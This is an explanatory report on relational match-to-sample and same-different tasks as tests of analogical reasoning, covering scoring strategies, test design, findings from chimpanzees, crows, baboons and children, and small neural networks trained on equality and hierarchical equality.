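# Relational match-to-sample and same-different tasks as tests of analogical reasoning in neural networks

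## What same-different and relational matching tasks ask

Same-different and match-to-sample tasks test whether a subject can respond to the relation between things as well as to the things themselves. In a same-different task, the subject looks at two items and reports whether they are alike. In match-to-sample, the subject looks at a sample and picks which of several options goes with it. Psychologists have used both for decades with pigeons, monkeys and children. In 1983 David Premack, a psychologist who taught chimpanzees to communicate with tokens, described a harder task that combines the two, relational match-to-sample (RMTS). In RMTS the sample is a pair, and the right option is the pair with the same internal relation. If the sample is AA, the right choice is BB rather than CD, even though neither option shares a letter with the sample.

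Neural networks entered this discussion around 2000, when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that common kinds of network could not learn even simple identity in a way that generalizes to new items without built-in symbols. Networks have become far more capable since, but they can still do well on many tests by relying on how items look. Relational match-to-sample (RMTS) removes most of the visual cues that would help them do this.

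### Three tasks in order of difficulty

The easiest task is identity matching, in which a subject shown A must choose A over B. Hochmann, Tuerk and colleagues (2017), in *Children's representation of abstract relations in relational/array match-to-sample tasks*, point out that a subject can do this by holding the sample in memory and selecting whatever matches it, without representing the relation "same". Honeybees, pigeons and ten-month-old infants all succeed at it.

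Same-different judgment is harder than identity matching. The subject learns, with feedback, to make one response to AA, BB and CC and another to AB, CD and EF, and passes if it responds correctly to new pairs such as XX and YZ. Remembering particular items doesn't help with them, so the subject has to sort pairs by their relation. Shivaram, Shao and colleagues (2026) note in *The Role of Language in Forming the Concepts Same and Different* that pigeons pass identity matching but fail the same-different task with two items.

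Relational match-to-sample (RMTS) comes last because the subject has to work out the relation in the sample and in each option, then compare them. In *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks*, Puebla and Bowers (2024) add that this requires, at least in principle, somewhere to store the relations during the comparison. They gave all three tasks to image networks. Identity-matching images held three shapes, same-different images two, and RMTS images six, with the sample pair at the top and a candidate pair in each lower corner. Because six shapes crowd the image, they also built a four-shape version in which the network has to decide whether two pairs show the same relation.

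That yes/no form has the cleanest definition. Call the items a, b, c and d, and let [a=b] be 1 if a and b are identical and 0 if they are not. The label is true when [a=b] equals [c=d]. There are four cases:

| First pair | Second pair | Example | [a=b] | [c=d] | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | AA, BB | 1 | 1 | true |
| different | different | AB, CD | 0 | 0 | true |
| same | different | AA, CD | 1 | 0 | false |
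| different | same | AB, EE | 0 | 1 | false |

Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, call this hierarchical equality and observe that it takes three equality judgments, one for each pair and a third that compares the two resulting truth values rather than the letters. Puebla and Bowers call the yes/no form "second-order same-different", while Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, call it RMTS. This report uses RMTS to mean the version with options to choose from.

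If the four cases are equally common, neither pair alone predicts the label. For example, half of the trials that begin with a "same" pair are true and half are false. If an experimenter instead drew every item at random from a set of twenty, two items would match only 5% of the time, about 90% of trials would be different/different, and a network that always answered "true" would score above 90%.

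### What each strategy scores

In one trial, the sample is AA and the options are BB and CD. In another, the sample is AB and the options are EE and CD. A subject that looks for the sample's letters among the options finds none in either trial and has to guess, so it averages 50%. A subject that always picks the doubled pair is right to choose BB in the first trial but wrong to choose EE in the second, so it also averages 50%.

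A subject that codes each pair as "same" or "different" and then compares the codes gets both trials right. This coding makes the hard task easy, because finding the option with the same code as the sample is ordinary identity matching. Directly checking whether [a=b] equals [c=d] for each option gives the same choices, so no set of answers could distinguish the two strategies.

In another version of the task, the wrong option reuses a letter from the sample. For example, the sample is AA and the options are BB and AC. BB is the relational match because it keeps the sample's pattern with new items. AC is the object match because it reuses a sample item but breaks the pattern. For a sample of AB, the options could be CD and AA. Christie and Gentner (2007), in *Relational Similarity in Identity Relation*, used trials like the first example with children and adults. The table gives the expected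 share of relational choices for each strategy when "same" and "different" samples are equally common.

| Strategy | AA: BB or CD | AB: CD or EE | Average, no shared items | AA: BB or AC | AB: CD or AA | Average, object match present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Match items | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always choose the doubled pair | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
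| Code each pair, compare codes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Apply the rule | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Surface matching means choosing by shared items, colours, shapes or tokens. When neither choice shares an item with the sample, a model that matches items scores 50%, the same as one that guesses. When the wrong choice shares an item with the sample, the item-matching model scores 0% and the guessing model still scores 50%, so only this second design can distinguish surface matching from guessing. A habit of always choosing the pair of identical items can't be detected from the average score in either design, only by scoring "same" and "different" samples separately.

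A drawback of the second design is that neither option is strictly wrong, since AC does resemble AA. *Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) sets the two kinds of match against each other in models that take images and text. For this reason, it treats the relational rate (the share of trials on which the subject takes the relational match) as a measure of bias, not accuracy. *Population differences in performance on Relational Match to Sample (RMTS)* (Kroupin and Carey, 2021) describes adults who split about evenly between the relational match and the object match. Those adults can match relations, since adults pass ordinary RMTS without training. A low relational rate can mean that the subject prefers objects, so it is weak evidence that the subject can't see the relation.

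A rate near 50% is even harder to interpret. In *Relational Reasoning Across Cultures*, Carstensen, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave Korean three-year-olds a version of the task in which pairs of blocks set off a music box. When one option fitted an object-based explanation and the other a relational one, 29 of 55 children chose the relational option. The children may have had no preference, or they may not have understood the task and chosen at random, though the researchers think this unlikely but cannot exclude it. The best way to tell these apart is to test the same population both with and without an object match. A subject that scores near 100% with no shared items and 50% with an object match has a divided preference, while one that scores 50% on both may well be guessing.

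### Conditions for a fair test

Five checks decide how much a good score is worth.

- Held-out items. A subject that has met a trial before may simply remember the answer. Kroupin and Carey note that training for animals can run to 60,000 trials, which forces experimenters to repeat stimuli, and that most of the primates who did well on the trained sets failed on new ones. Geiger and colleagues train their networks on pairs from one vocabulary and test them on pairs from another, with no item in common. An out-of-distribution test goes further and uses items of a different kind. Puebla and Bowers train on one family of outline shapes and test on thirteen others that follow the same rule but look different, some of them filled in with black.
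- Balanced "same" and "different" samples. Christie and Gentner (2014), in *Language Helps Children Succeed on a Classic Analogy Task*, gave children only "same" samples, to avoid overloading them. Hochmann and colleagues objected that a child could pass such a test with the single rule "choose same". Shivaram and colleagues then ran three groups of children, one with eight "same" trials, one with eight "different" trials and one with four of each.
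- Counterbalanced positions. The right option has to appear equally often in each place, or a habit of pointing left will earn points. Language models have such habits too. Minegishi and colleagues found that some models lean towards answering "A" whatever the question, so they presented every trial in both orders and averaged.
- No leftover cue. Two identical shapes side by side make a symmetrical picture, and they are also less varied than two different shapes, so a subject could match symmetry to symmetry or variety to variety without any idea of sameness. Experimenters can also plant a cue on purpose, to see whether a network falls for it: *On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks* (2022) describes versions of these tasks in which background colour is a misleading feature.
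- Enough trials. A guesser gets at least six out of eight right about 14% of the time, and at least twelve out of sixteen about 4% of the time, though both are scores of 75%. Shivaram and colleagues moved from eight trials to sixteen in their second experiment. Over the 729 trials that Minegishi and colleagues used, a guesser would usually land between 46% and 54%.

Studies with children often add catch trials, which anyone who understands the instructions should pass. Shivaram and colleagues showed children a blue fish and asked whether a red fish or a yellow cup was more like it. They left children who failed a catch trial out of the analysis.

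### Why this counts as analogy

An analogy is a relation between relations. "Puppy is to dog as kitten is to cat" holds because the relation inside the first pair is the same as the relation inside the second, even though puppies are not kittens. RMTS keeps this structure and little else, as in "A is to A as B is to B". *Same/Different Concept Learning by Capuchin Monkeys in Matching-to-Sample Tasks* calls relations between items first-order and relations between relations second-order. Kroupin and Carey call RMTS "arguably the most basic case of analogical mapping". Christie and Gentner point out that a child needs no knowledge of causes or of the world to see that two squares are identical, so ignorance of the subject matter cannot explain a failure.

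RMTS leaves out much of what people do with analogies. Each pair has only one relation, so there is no need to work out which item in one pair corresponds to which item in the other. *An investigation of reasoning by analogy in schizophrenia and autism spectrum disorder* uses picture problems that do require this. Each problem shows two scenes of five objects, people or animals, with relations such as chasing or pulling among them. An arrow marks one item in the upper scene, and the participant has to find its counterpart in the lower one. Some problems involve two relations, and the counterpart has to fit both. Some problems also contain a distractor.

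RMTS also shows the subject both halves of the analogy. In everyday life, the useful precedent is usually in memory, and the hard part may be thinking of it at all. Researchers study this kind of retrieval separately. In *Can a relational mindset boost analogical retrieval?*, participants read one set of passages, later read another set, and noted which of the earlier passages each new one brought to mind. A network could perform perfectly on RMTS and still be very bad at retrieval.

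Researchers also disagree about what success on these tasks implies. Some, including Premack and Marcus, take it as a sign that the solver has an internal symbol for "same". Geiger and colleagues consider this circular. Newborns are sensitive to repetition and bees can learn to match, so the inference would attribute symbols to nearly every creature and would not explain why some versions of the task are much harder than others.

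### Looking inside a network

Researchers can inspect a neural network's internal parts as well as its answers. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, represent a simplified hierarchical equality task, with ones and zeros as items, as a circuit with three gates, one for each equality judgment. They also give a second circuit that produces the same answer for every input, but no part of it computes just whether the items in the second pair are equal. Researchers can distinguish the two circuits only by inspecting their parts.

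A neural network turns its input into successive layers of numbers, and researchers can read or overwrite any of them. Many of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind current chat models. Transformers have units called attention heads, which move information between positions in the input.

Activation patching means copying internal activity from one run of a network into another. Suppose a network answers "false" for AA, CD and "true" for AA, BB. The researcher repeats the first run, but replaces the activity at one place with the activity from the same place in the second run. If the answer changes to "true", that place carries something the answer depends on. This could be whether the second pair matches or just which letters it contains, and the researcher needs further swaps to tell. Lepori and colleagues used images of two objects that differ only in colour.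 If they patch in only the matching colour from another image, the network should report "same".

Ablation means switching off parts of a network, often by setting their output to zero, to find out what the network can no longer do. Because any damage may lower a score, a careful study also switches off the same number of randomly chosen parts and compares the two drops in score.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares how a network groups inputs internally with the grouping a hypothesis predicts. A researcher gives the network the pairs AA, BB and AC, records one layer's activity for each, and measures how similar the three records are. If the layer groups pairs by relation, AA should be close to BB and far from AC. If it groups them by item, AA should be close to AC. The researcher then correlates the measured similarities with each prediction, layer by layer. RSA alone is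 correlational, so it can't show whether later layers use the grouping. Testing that requires patching or ablation.

Chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a model writes before it answers, complicates the interpretation of these tasks. Minegishi and colleagues elicit it with the prompt "Let's think step by step". A model can then carry out the coding strategy in text by writing "same" beside the sample and beside one of the options, which leaves only two identical words to match. A model that answers directly has to do any such coding in its internal activity, so a model's score with chain of thought may be weak evidence of how it answers without it.

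## Chimpanzees, crows, baboons and children on relational matching

Premack designed RMTS to test whether apes can reason by analogy, and at first success seemed to depend on language. Sarah, a chimpanzee who had learned to use plastic tokens as words, including "same" and "different", passed. Chimpanzees without this training failed, although they could match an apple to an apple.

Thompson, Oden and Boysen (1997), in *Language-naive chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) judge relations between relations*, tested which part of Sarah's training had enabled her to match relations. They compared her with three chimpanzees who had no language training but had used number tokens and had learned to associate arbitrary tokens with abstract relations. Every choice on the relational trials was rewarded, right or wrong, so the animals couldn't learn the answers from the rewards. The three did as well as Sarah.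 Christie and Gentner report that all four reached 75% correct in as few as 32 trials, while a fifth chimpanzee, who had never been trained with the tokens, still hadn't reached it after well over a hundred. Thompson and colleagues concluded that experience with tokens for relations mattered and that language was unnecessary, but they had only one untrained animal for comparison. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin’s mistake*, cite later work by the psychologist Jennifer Vonk in which three orangutans and a gorilla passed RMTS without symbol training.

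### Crows and monkeys without tokens

Two hooded crows provide some of the best evidence that an animal can match relations without tokens. In *Crows Spontaneously Exhibit Analogical Reasoning*, Smirnova, Zorina and colleagues (2015) first taught the birds identity matching by colour, by shape and by the number of items on a card, then switched to cards that showed pairs. Each session mixed 36 identity trials, on which one option repeated the sample's shapes or colours, with 12 relational trials, on which neither option did. The crow found mealworms whichever card it chose on the relational trials.

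The experimenters ran eight sessions with pairs that differed in size, eight in shape and eight in colour. Across the first session of each kind (36 relational trials per bird), one crow chose the relational match 27 times (75%) and the other 29 times (81%). Over all 288 relational trials, they chose it 69% and 75% of the time. Scores didn't rise from session to session, so the crows seem to have had the skill before testing began. However, on the identity trials, which did reward correct choices, the correct pair also shared the sample's relation, so the food reinforced relational choices as well. This can't explain much of their performance in the very first session, when the crows made 9 and 11 relational choices out of 12.

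*Analogical reasoning in amazons* (Obozova, Smirnova and colleagues) found the same spontaneous success in parrots. A later review, *How do crows and parrots come to spontaneously perceive relations-between-relations?* (Smirnova, Obozova and colleagues), suggests that this success may depend heavily on the kind of identity matching the birds had practised beforehand.

Monkeys have needed far more practice. Fagot and Thompson, in *Generalized Relational Matching by Guinea Baboons*, gave 29 baboons free access to touch screens. Six learned RMTS with pairs, each after 15,400 to 32,100 trials, and the other 23 never did. Five of the six then transferred to new pairs, even when the wrong pair contained a shape from the sample, so they weren't matching items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Monkeys Might Be More Logical Than We Think*, one baboon that had needed 179 blocks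 of 100 trials to learn the task needed only 39 to relearn it a year later, and another went from 154 blocks to 17. In *Same/Different Concept Learning by Capuchin Monkeys in Matching-to-Sample Tasks*, only one of five monkeys succeeded.

### How mixed does it look?

Pigeons and baboons do much better at relational matching when a larger array replaces each pair of items. In *Discriminating the relation between relations* (2001), Fagot, Wasserman and Young taught two baboons to match arrays of 16 pictures that were either all alike or all different, and the baboons transferred this to samples made of new pictures. Cook and Wasserman also succeeded with pigeons using 16-item arrays in *Learning and transfer of relational matching-to-sample by pigeons* (2007). It is odd that more items help if the animal is judging a relation, since two As are as good an example of "same" as sixteen.

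Edward Wasserman, a psychologist who worked on both of these studies and on the crows, explains the oddity by variability. An array of 16 different icons looks mixed and an array of 16 identical icons doesn't, so an animal could match a mixed sample to the mixed option without comparing any icon with any other. Wasserman and his colleagues measure the mixture by its entropy, a quantity from information theory counted in bits. Suppose an array has N icons, of which s are copies of one icon and the remaining d are each unique. Hochmann and colleagues use a formula that comes to this:

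H = (d/N) × log₂(N) + (s/N) × log₂(N/s)

With 16 identical icons, d is 0 and s is 16, so the first term is 0, the second is log₂(1), and the entropy is 0 bits. With 16 different icons, only the first term is left, and the entropy is log₂(16), or 4 bits. An array with eight copies of one icon and eight unique icons has 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 bits. Pairs range only from 0 bits for AA to log₂(2), or 1 bit, for AB. An animal that can tell 0 bits from 4 but not from 1 will therefore pass the task with 16 icons and fail it with pairs.

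Fagot and colleagues tested this by cutting the baboons' samples from 16 icons to two. According to Penn and colleagues, performance on "same" samples didn't change, while performance on "different" samples fell to chance. The same cut had almost no effect on two human participants. The variability account predicts the baboons' asymmetry. A two-icon "same" sample (AA) still has the same entropy as the all-same option, but the entropy of a "different" sample falls from 4 bits to 1 when it is cut to two icons (AB). If perceived variability grows with the logarithm of H + 1, a curve that Hochmann and colleagues later fitted to children's choices, 1 bit lies 43% of the way from 0 to 4 on that scale, so the animal has little reason to prefer either option.

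Two results from same-different tasks also fit the entropy account. Pigeons and baboons that had learned to tell 16 identical icons from 16 different ones transferred to arrays of eight but not to pairs, and the pigeons responded "same" to AB about as often as to AA. The animals also responded the same way to arrays with equal entropy, whatever the mix of icons. An array with 13 copies of one icon and three other icons, all different, has about 1 bit of entropy, the same as AB, and both species had trouble telling it from 16 identical icons.

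Hochmann and colleagues raise the possibility that any animal given tens of thousands of trials might become sensitive enough to notice a difference of 1 bit of entropy, which could explain how some baboons eventually passed with pairs. Flemming, Thompson and Fagot (2013), in *Baboons, like humans, solve analogy by categorical abstraction of relations*, tested whether subjects match by entropy or by categorical relations, using eight people and eight baboons that had already passed RMTS. The samples had four shapes, and the options were always all-same (0 bits) or all-different (2 bits). After training on uniform samples, the subjects also saw mixed ones: AAAB (0.81 bits), AABB (1.0) and AABC (1.5). A subject that picked the option with the closer entropy should match AAAB to "same" and choose at random on AABB. Both species instead matched all three to "different" more often than chance,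 and wavered only when the odd shape in AAAB came first or last.

This result rules out the closer-entropy rule, but it doesn't prove, as Flemming and colleagues claim, that baboons sort relations into categories. These baboons had spent thousands of trials learning to tell pairs with 0 bits from pairs with 1 bit. An animal that used a variability cut-off somewhere below 1 bit would also put AABB and AABC with "different", and would find AAAB the hardest. The results therefore fit either such a cut-off or a concept of "not all the same".

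### When children pass

Premack wrote in 1983 that children fail RMTS before about age four, pass with "same" samples at about four and a half, and may be six before they pass with "different" samples as well. The study he based this on was still unpublished in 2017.

Christie and Gentner gave eight trials to children aged two, three and four. The sample was always an identical pair, and the choices shared no items with it that could distract the children. The two-year-olds chose the relational match 55% of the time and the three-year-olds 56%, neither distinguishable from guessing. The four-year-olds did so 65% of the time. Four practice trials with correction didn't help the two younger groups.

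Words did help in two experiments. In one, the child taught a puppet to say "same" or "different" about picture cards and then did RMTS without hearing either word again. Three-year-olds' scores rose to 69%, with those who had learned the words quickly scoring 83% and those who had learned them slowly scoring 57%. Two-year-olds stayed at chance. In the other, the experimenter called the sample a "truffet" and asked which of the two options was also a truffet. This helped at every age, with scores of 65%, 71% and 79%. A made-up word gives no information about sameness. Christie and Gentner think it prompted children to compare the cards, because even very young children expect things with the same name to be alike. Every sample was a "same" pair, so Hochmann and colleagues' objection about the rule "choose same" applies to all of these gains.

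Hochmann and colleagues used both kinds of sample and varied the number of icons as experimenters had done with baboons. Each group had 24 children, who did eight training trials with feedback and then at least eight without. The table gives the percentage correct on the trials without feedback.

| Test | Age 3 | Age 4 | Age 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | not tested | 54% | 71% |
| 16 icons, 0 against 4 bits | 66% | 86% | not tested |
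| Pairs, after training on 16 icons | 54% | 67% | 73% |
| 16 icons, 0 against 1 bit | 52% | 65% | not tested |
| Pairs, after the 0-against-1 test | 49% | 67% | not tested |

The three-year-olds' results resemble the 2001 baboon results. The children pass only when the arrays differ by 4 bits, and their success doesn't carry over to pairs. The fourth row is the most informative because the children fail there even with 16 icons in each array, so having more items isn't what helps them.

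The averages for older children combine two groups. Of the 24 five-year-olds who started with pairs, seven got all eight test trials right, and the other 17 together scored 60%, which wasn't reliably above chance. The experimenters asked each child to explain the last two choices. Almost every explanation from a child with a perfect score mentioned the relation, usually with the words "same" or "different". The other children never mentioned it and said things like "because this one is round and this one is round". So the rise in the average between four and five seems to come from a few more children recognizing the relation, and those children did so almost at once.

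Adults hit on it immediately. In the 16-icon version, 99% of 98 adults recruited online chose correctly on the first trial, before any feedback.

### From matching objects to matching relations

The answer about roundness fits a wider pattern in childhood. Preschoolers asked "duck is to duckling as tiger is to what?" often say "duckling", as *Spontaneous relational and object similarity in wild bumblebees* notes, and older children say "cub". Dedre Gentner, the psychologist behind much of this work, calls the change the relational shift. Young children look first for similar objects, and start to look for similar relations only when they are older.

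Her explanation is that children learn to see relations, with help from comparison and from words. Christie and Gentner's results with three-year-olds give some support to the role of comparison. The children received no correction, yet they went from 42% on their first three trials to 69% on their last three, perhaps because seeing several examples of "same" made it easier to notice. Hochmann and colleagues suggest two other possible explanations, both from general development. Between three and six, children get better at taking in a whole scene as well as its parts, and at suppressing a tempting response. A child may consider the relational answer but be unable to resist choosing the object that looks right.

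These explanations don't exclude each other, and the age of the shift isn't fixed. Carstensen and colleagues' Korean three-year-olds, who divided almost evenly between the object match and the relational match, may have been close to making it. The kind of relation matters too. Earlier studies had used size, shape or colour, but Zhu (2025), in *Preschoolers Represent Abstract Relations Predicated on Kind Membership*, tested whether children could match pairs based on whether the two things were of the same kind. Four-year-olds failed without training. Four- and five-year-olds passed after training with noun labels, but three-year-olds still failed. With unfamiliar kinds, nouns helped but adjectives didn't, so the label seems to work by directing attention to each item's kind.

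### Is there a gap between people and animals?

Penn and colleagues accept that many species pass these tasks, but argue that neither the same-different task nor relational match-to-sample could, even in principle, show that an animal has an abstract concept of sameness. A subject can reduce each array to a single number, its variability, and then follow a learned rule such as "if the sample's variability is low, choose the array with low variability". They call the first step chunking. It discards the items and the relation between them, so the second step is an ordinary conditional habit.

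They also point to how little the animals' skill generalizes. In a study by Dalila Bovet and Jacques Vauclair, baboons passed a same-different task on appearance and separately learned to sort objects into food and non-food. They then needed an average of 14,576 more trials before they could reliably judge whether two new objects belonged to the same category. A person who has the concept "same" would expect to apply it to both appearance and category.

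Penn and colleagues also deny that RMTS is a form of analogy. An analogy between "John loves Mary" and another couple has to keep track of who loves whom, whereas two identical squares don't play different roles. The only evidence of an animal solving richer analogies comes from Sarah, who in 1981 reportedly judged that a padlock is to a key as a tin can is to a can opener, and nobody has replicated that result. Researchers who followed up her success on geometric analogies found that she was counting differences. She treated a change of colour and shape as equivalent to a change of size and filling because each involved two changes.

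Wasserman and his colleagues see the difference between people and other animals as one of degree. After the crow results, they wrote that relational reasoning can "no longer be deemed to be the unique pinnacle of human cognition", but said it would be premature to suppose that crows process the pairs as people do. On the graded view, people are sensitive to variability too. Flemming and colleagues mention that variability was the main basis of choice for up to 20% of people in a similar task. Wasserman and Michael Young have suggested that for human adults "same" might mean zero entropy and "different" anything above zero.

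Hochmann and colleagues have data against the suggestion that the words "same" and "different" refer to variability. About half of three-year-olds understand the words, and virtually all English-speaking four-year-olds do. Yet no three-year-old could reliably match arrays with 0 and 1 bits of entropy, and at most 37% of four-year-olds could. Children can therefore apply the words to pairs whose variability they can't tell apart.

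Evidence has also weakened Penn and colleagues' claim that people draw an abrupt line between "no variation" and "any variation" while other animals respond by degrees. Flemming and colleagues' baboons drew the line in the same place as people. In the 16-icon matching task of Hochmann and colleagues, only 28 of the 98 adults drew it. The other 70 matched a mixed array to whichever option it resembled more. They weren't tracking entropy either, since their choices changed most between four and eight odd icons, whereas choices based on entropy would have changed most between none and four.

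The case for a gap between humans and other animals is stronger for analogies with roles, which RMTS doesn't test and for which the animal evidence comes from a single chimpanzee. Whether the gap is inborn is a separate question. Gentner and Christie (2008), replying to Penn and colleagues, agreed that relational ability is central to human intelligence but traced it to an inborn capacity and a symbol system able to express relations, each of which strengthens the other. Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted?*, found the evidence for a gap convincing and asked whether external symbol systems produce it.

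### Symbols as a shortcut

Tokens and words may help because they give the subject a ready-made code for each pair, which reduces RMTS to identity matching. If so, it is an open question whether a subject who relies on such a code has used a trick or has shown the ability the test was meant to measure.

Flemming and colleagues count re-encoding a relation in abstract form as one of the requirements of analogy, whereas Penn and colleagues' argument implies that chunking is a trick, because the relation has lost its parts by the time it is compared. For RMTS, Flemming and colleagues have the better argument. Each pair has one relation and no roles, so a code of "same" or "different" keeps everything the task needs, and an adult who thinks "same, same" has dropped the parts too. Penn and colleagues' objection does hold for "John loves Mary", because encoding it only as "love" would lose who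 loves whom.

If coding is legitimate, we need to establish what the code stands for by testing how far it generalizes. The pigeons' code worked for eight icons but not for two. Human infants show the opposite limit. In *Representations of Abstract Relations in Infancy*, Hochmann (2022) measured the pupils of babies aged ten to twelve months as they listened to syllables. The infants recognized that four syllables were the same and generalized this to new sequences, but they failed with five or six. A single mental symbol for "same" should apply to any number of syllables, so the infants probably had something else, perhaps a record of one item with its repetitions.

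Having the symbol isn't enough either. Nearly every four-year-old knows the word "same", but only one of 24 got every trial right in Hochmann and colleagues' first test with pairs. The crows succeeded without a symbol. They had long practice at choosing the card that matched, and Smirnova and colleagues suspect that this gave them a concept of sameness broad enough to cover pairs.

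## Small networks trained on equality and on equality of equalities

The argument over neural networks and sameness began with a 1999 study of infants by Gary Marcus and three co-workers. Seven-month-olds heard about two minutes of invented three-word sentences that all followed one identity rule, a pattern defined only by which positions repeat. Some heard ABA sentences such as "ga ti ga" and others heard ABB sentences such as "ga ti ti". The test sentences used new words, such as "wo fe wo", and half of them broke the rule. In the first experiment, 15 of 16 infants attended longer to the sentences that broke it, so they had picked up something that didn't depend on particular syllables.

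Marcus's team gave the same problem to a simple recurrent network, a design common at the time that reads a sentence word by word and learns to predict the next word. It couldn't tell the two kinds of test sentence apart. The team concluded that infants learn rules over variables, such as "the first item is the same as the third", and that the popular networks couldn't represent such rules. They did not rule out that a network with built-in variables might succeed. In 2001 Marcus extended the argument to plain identity and to feed-forward networks, which pass an input through layers without loops.

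Within the year, Mark Seidenberg, Zoltan Dienes, Michiro Negishi and Jeffrey Elman, who had designed the simple recurrent network, all replied with reports of networks that learned at least part of the infants' task. Marcus objected to training with negative evidence, meaning examples labelled as wrong, because the infants never heard any. He also objected that an earlier model by Dienes needed sample sentences in the new vocabulary. Geiger and colleagues, who reopened the question in 2020, say the two sides never agreed on what kind of generalization would count.

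### Why a new item can defeat a network

Geiger and colleagues accept that the networks Marcus tested fail, and trace the failure to the way those networks receive their items. Suppose there are five items, A to E, and each has its own input unit. A is 10000, B is 01000, and so on. Training uses only A, B and C. After each example, the learning algorithm changes a weight by an amount proportional to the activity of the input unit it comes from:

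change in weight = −(learning rate) × (input activity) × (error signal)

The units for D and E are 0 in every training example, so their weights never change from their random starting values. The network's answer to DD or DE at test therefore depends on those random values, and more training on A, B and C can't help. The network also can't treat D like a similar item from training, because these codes are all equally far apart.

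Coding items by their properties still leaves a problem with properties that were absent from training. If there is one unit each for red, blue, square and circle, a network trained on red squares and blue circles can handle a blue square. But if the training items included no circles, the circle unit's weights are untrained. A unit for a graded quantity such as height avoids this problem because it is active for every item.

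Random vectors also avoid this problem. If each item is represented by, say, ten random numbers, all ten units are active for every item. Every example therefore trains every weight, and a new item passes through the same weights as the old ones. Modern networks usually represent words this way, except that training then adjusts the vectors.

Geiger and colleagues imitated this adjustment, which they call pretraining. They assigned arbitrary yes/no properties to each random vector, like "is blue" or "has four sides", and trained a small classifier to predict them. Training changed the vectors as well as the classifier's weights. They then discarded the classifier and kept the vectors, which now had some structure.

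### Equality by subtraction

A very small network can compute equality without any unit that stands for "same". Geiger and colleagues wrote one out by hand for items made of two numbers, a = (a₁, a₂) and b = (b₁, b₂). Its four hidden units use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0:

- ReLU(a₁ − b₁)
- ReLU(a₂ − b₂)
- ReLU(b₁ − a₁)
- ReLU(b₂ − a₂)

The sum |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| is the total distance between items a and b. It is 0 if the items are identical and positive otherwise. A final step turns the sum into a probability of "different". For a = (0.3, −0.5) and an identical b, the sum is 0 and the probability is exactly 0.5. For b = (0.1, 0.2), the sum is 0.9 and the probability is 0.71. The network answers "different" whenever the probability exceeds 0.5.

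This solution needs the tie at 0.5 to count as "same". Otherwise the network needs a small threshold, and it will classify any two items closer together than the threshold as the same. Geiger and colleagues prove that no network of this kind can avoid the problem. Its output changes continuously, so if the output for (x, x) is strictly on the "same" side of 0.5, so is the output for x paired with any item close enough to x. The threshold can be as small as one likes, so the network can come arbitrarily close to a perfect solution without reaching it.

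Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, built a different solution. Their network adds up the numbers in each item to get two totals, S and T, and computes

f = |S + T| − ρ|S − T|

where ρ is a large positive weight. A positive f means "same". If the items are identical, the second term vanishes and f is positive. If they are different, f is negative with probability (2/π) × arctan(ρ), which is 50% for ρ = 1, about 94% for ρ = 10 and above 99% for ρ = 100. The network reduces each item to a single number before comparing, and still works because two random items rarely have nearly equal totals.

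### The four experiments

Because training may not find a solution that can be written down, Geiger and colleagues trained networks on random or pretrained vectors and tested them on entirely held-out items. They report results for the best learning rate and network size in their search, averaged over 20 runs, so networks with typical settings may do worse.

| Task | Network | Training needed for near-perfect accuracy |
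|---|---|---|
| a = b | One hidden layer | About 1,000 examples |
| Produce ABA sequences | Recurrent | Tens of thousands, with repeats |
| (a = b) = (c = d) | One hidden layer | Nearly 100,000 examples |
| (a = b) = (c = d) | Two hidden layers | Over 20,000 examples |
| (a = b) = (c = d) | The a = b network used three times | Under 2,000 further examples |

In the first experiment, the network received pairs, half with identical members and half with different ones, and no pair was repeated. Its accuracy rose above chance almost immediately. Pretrained vectors sped up learning, and those pretrained on ten properties helped more than those pretrained on three.

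The second experiment answered Marcus's objection about negative evidence. An ordinary language model picks its next word from a fixed list, so it can't produce a word that was missing from training. Geiger and colleagues had their recurrent network output a vector instead, and took the item with the nearest vector as its prediction. They trained it on all 380 ABA sequences that can be made from 20 items, then gave it a new item x as a first element. The network passed if it produced an item different from x, then produced x, and then stopped. It learned to do this from positive examples alone, but only after dozens of passes through the same sequences, and it mastered the training items long before it could handle new ones. Pretrained vectors didn't help.

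The infants had to tell ABA from ABB, which isn't quite the same as producing an ABA sequence. They also had far less practice, as the ABA group heard 16 sentences, three times each.

The third experiment used hierarchical equality, the yes/no form of relational match-to-sample, with the four cases equally common. A network with one hidden layer eventually learned the task, but adding a second layer cut the number of training examples needed by a factor of almost five. Geiger and colleagues had expected this, because a deeper network can work out the two equalities first and then compare them. Pretrained vectors reduced the number further, to a little over 10,000.

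In the fourth experiment they made that order explicit by training a network only on a = b, then applying it with the same weights to the first pair, the second pair, and the two sets of hidden activity these produced. This resembles the training of the chimpanzees who managed relational matching after practice with tokens for "same" and "different". The combined network did better than chance on the hierarchical task without any training on it.

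The subtraction network helps to explain why. All its hidden units are 0 for any identical pair, so AA and BB produce the same hidden values, and the third use of the network correctly finds them equal. AA and CD produce different values, so the network correctly answers "different". But AB and CD also produce different values, both non-zero, so the network would answer "different" even though the relations match. It would score 75% on a balanced test. The trained networks showed a related weakness. Before they had much practice on the hierarchical task, they did well on the mixed cases (same/different and different/same) and poorly on same/same and different/different. Different/different remained the hardest throughout. Premack similarly thought that "different" samples were harder for children.

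These results refute the claim that ordinary networks need a built-in symbol for sameness to apply it to new items. The networks are less convincing as a model of how people learn sameness. The researchers designed the efficient network in the fourth experiment to compare each pair and then compare the comparisons. They do not explain how a learner would discover this structure, though they point to methods for learning how to combine modules. The networks that had to find their own structure needed tens of thousands of examples, while people in experiments on sequence rules get dozens or hundreds.

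Sameness here also means exact identity, so two photographs of one apple would count as different. The new vectors were not in the training set, but they came from the same random source as the training vectors. In this report's terms, they were held-out items and not an out-of-distribution test.

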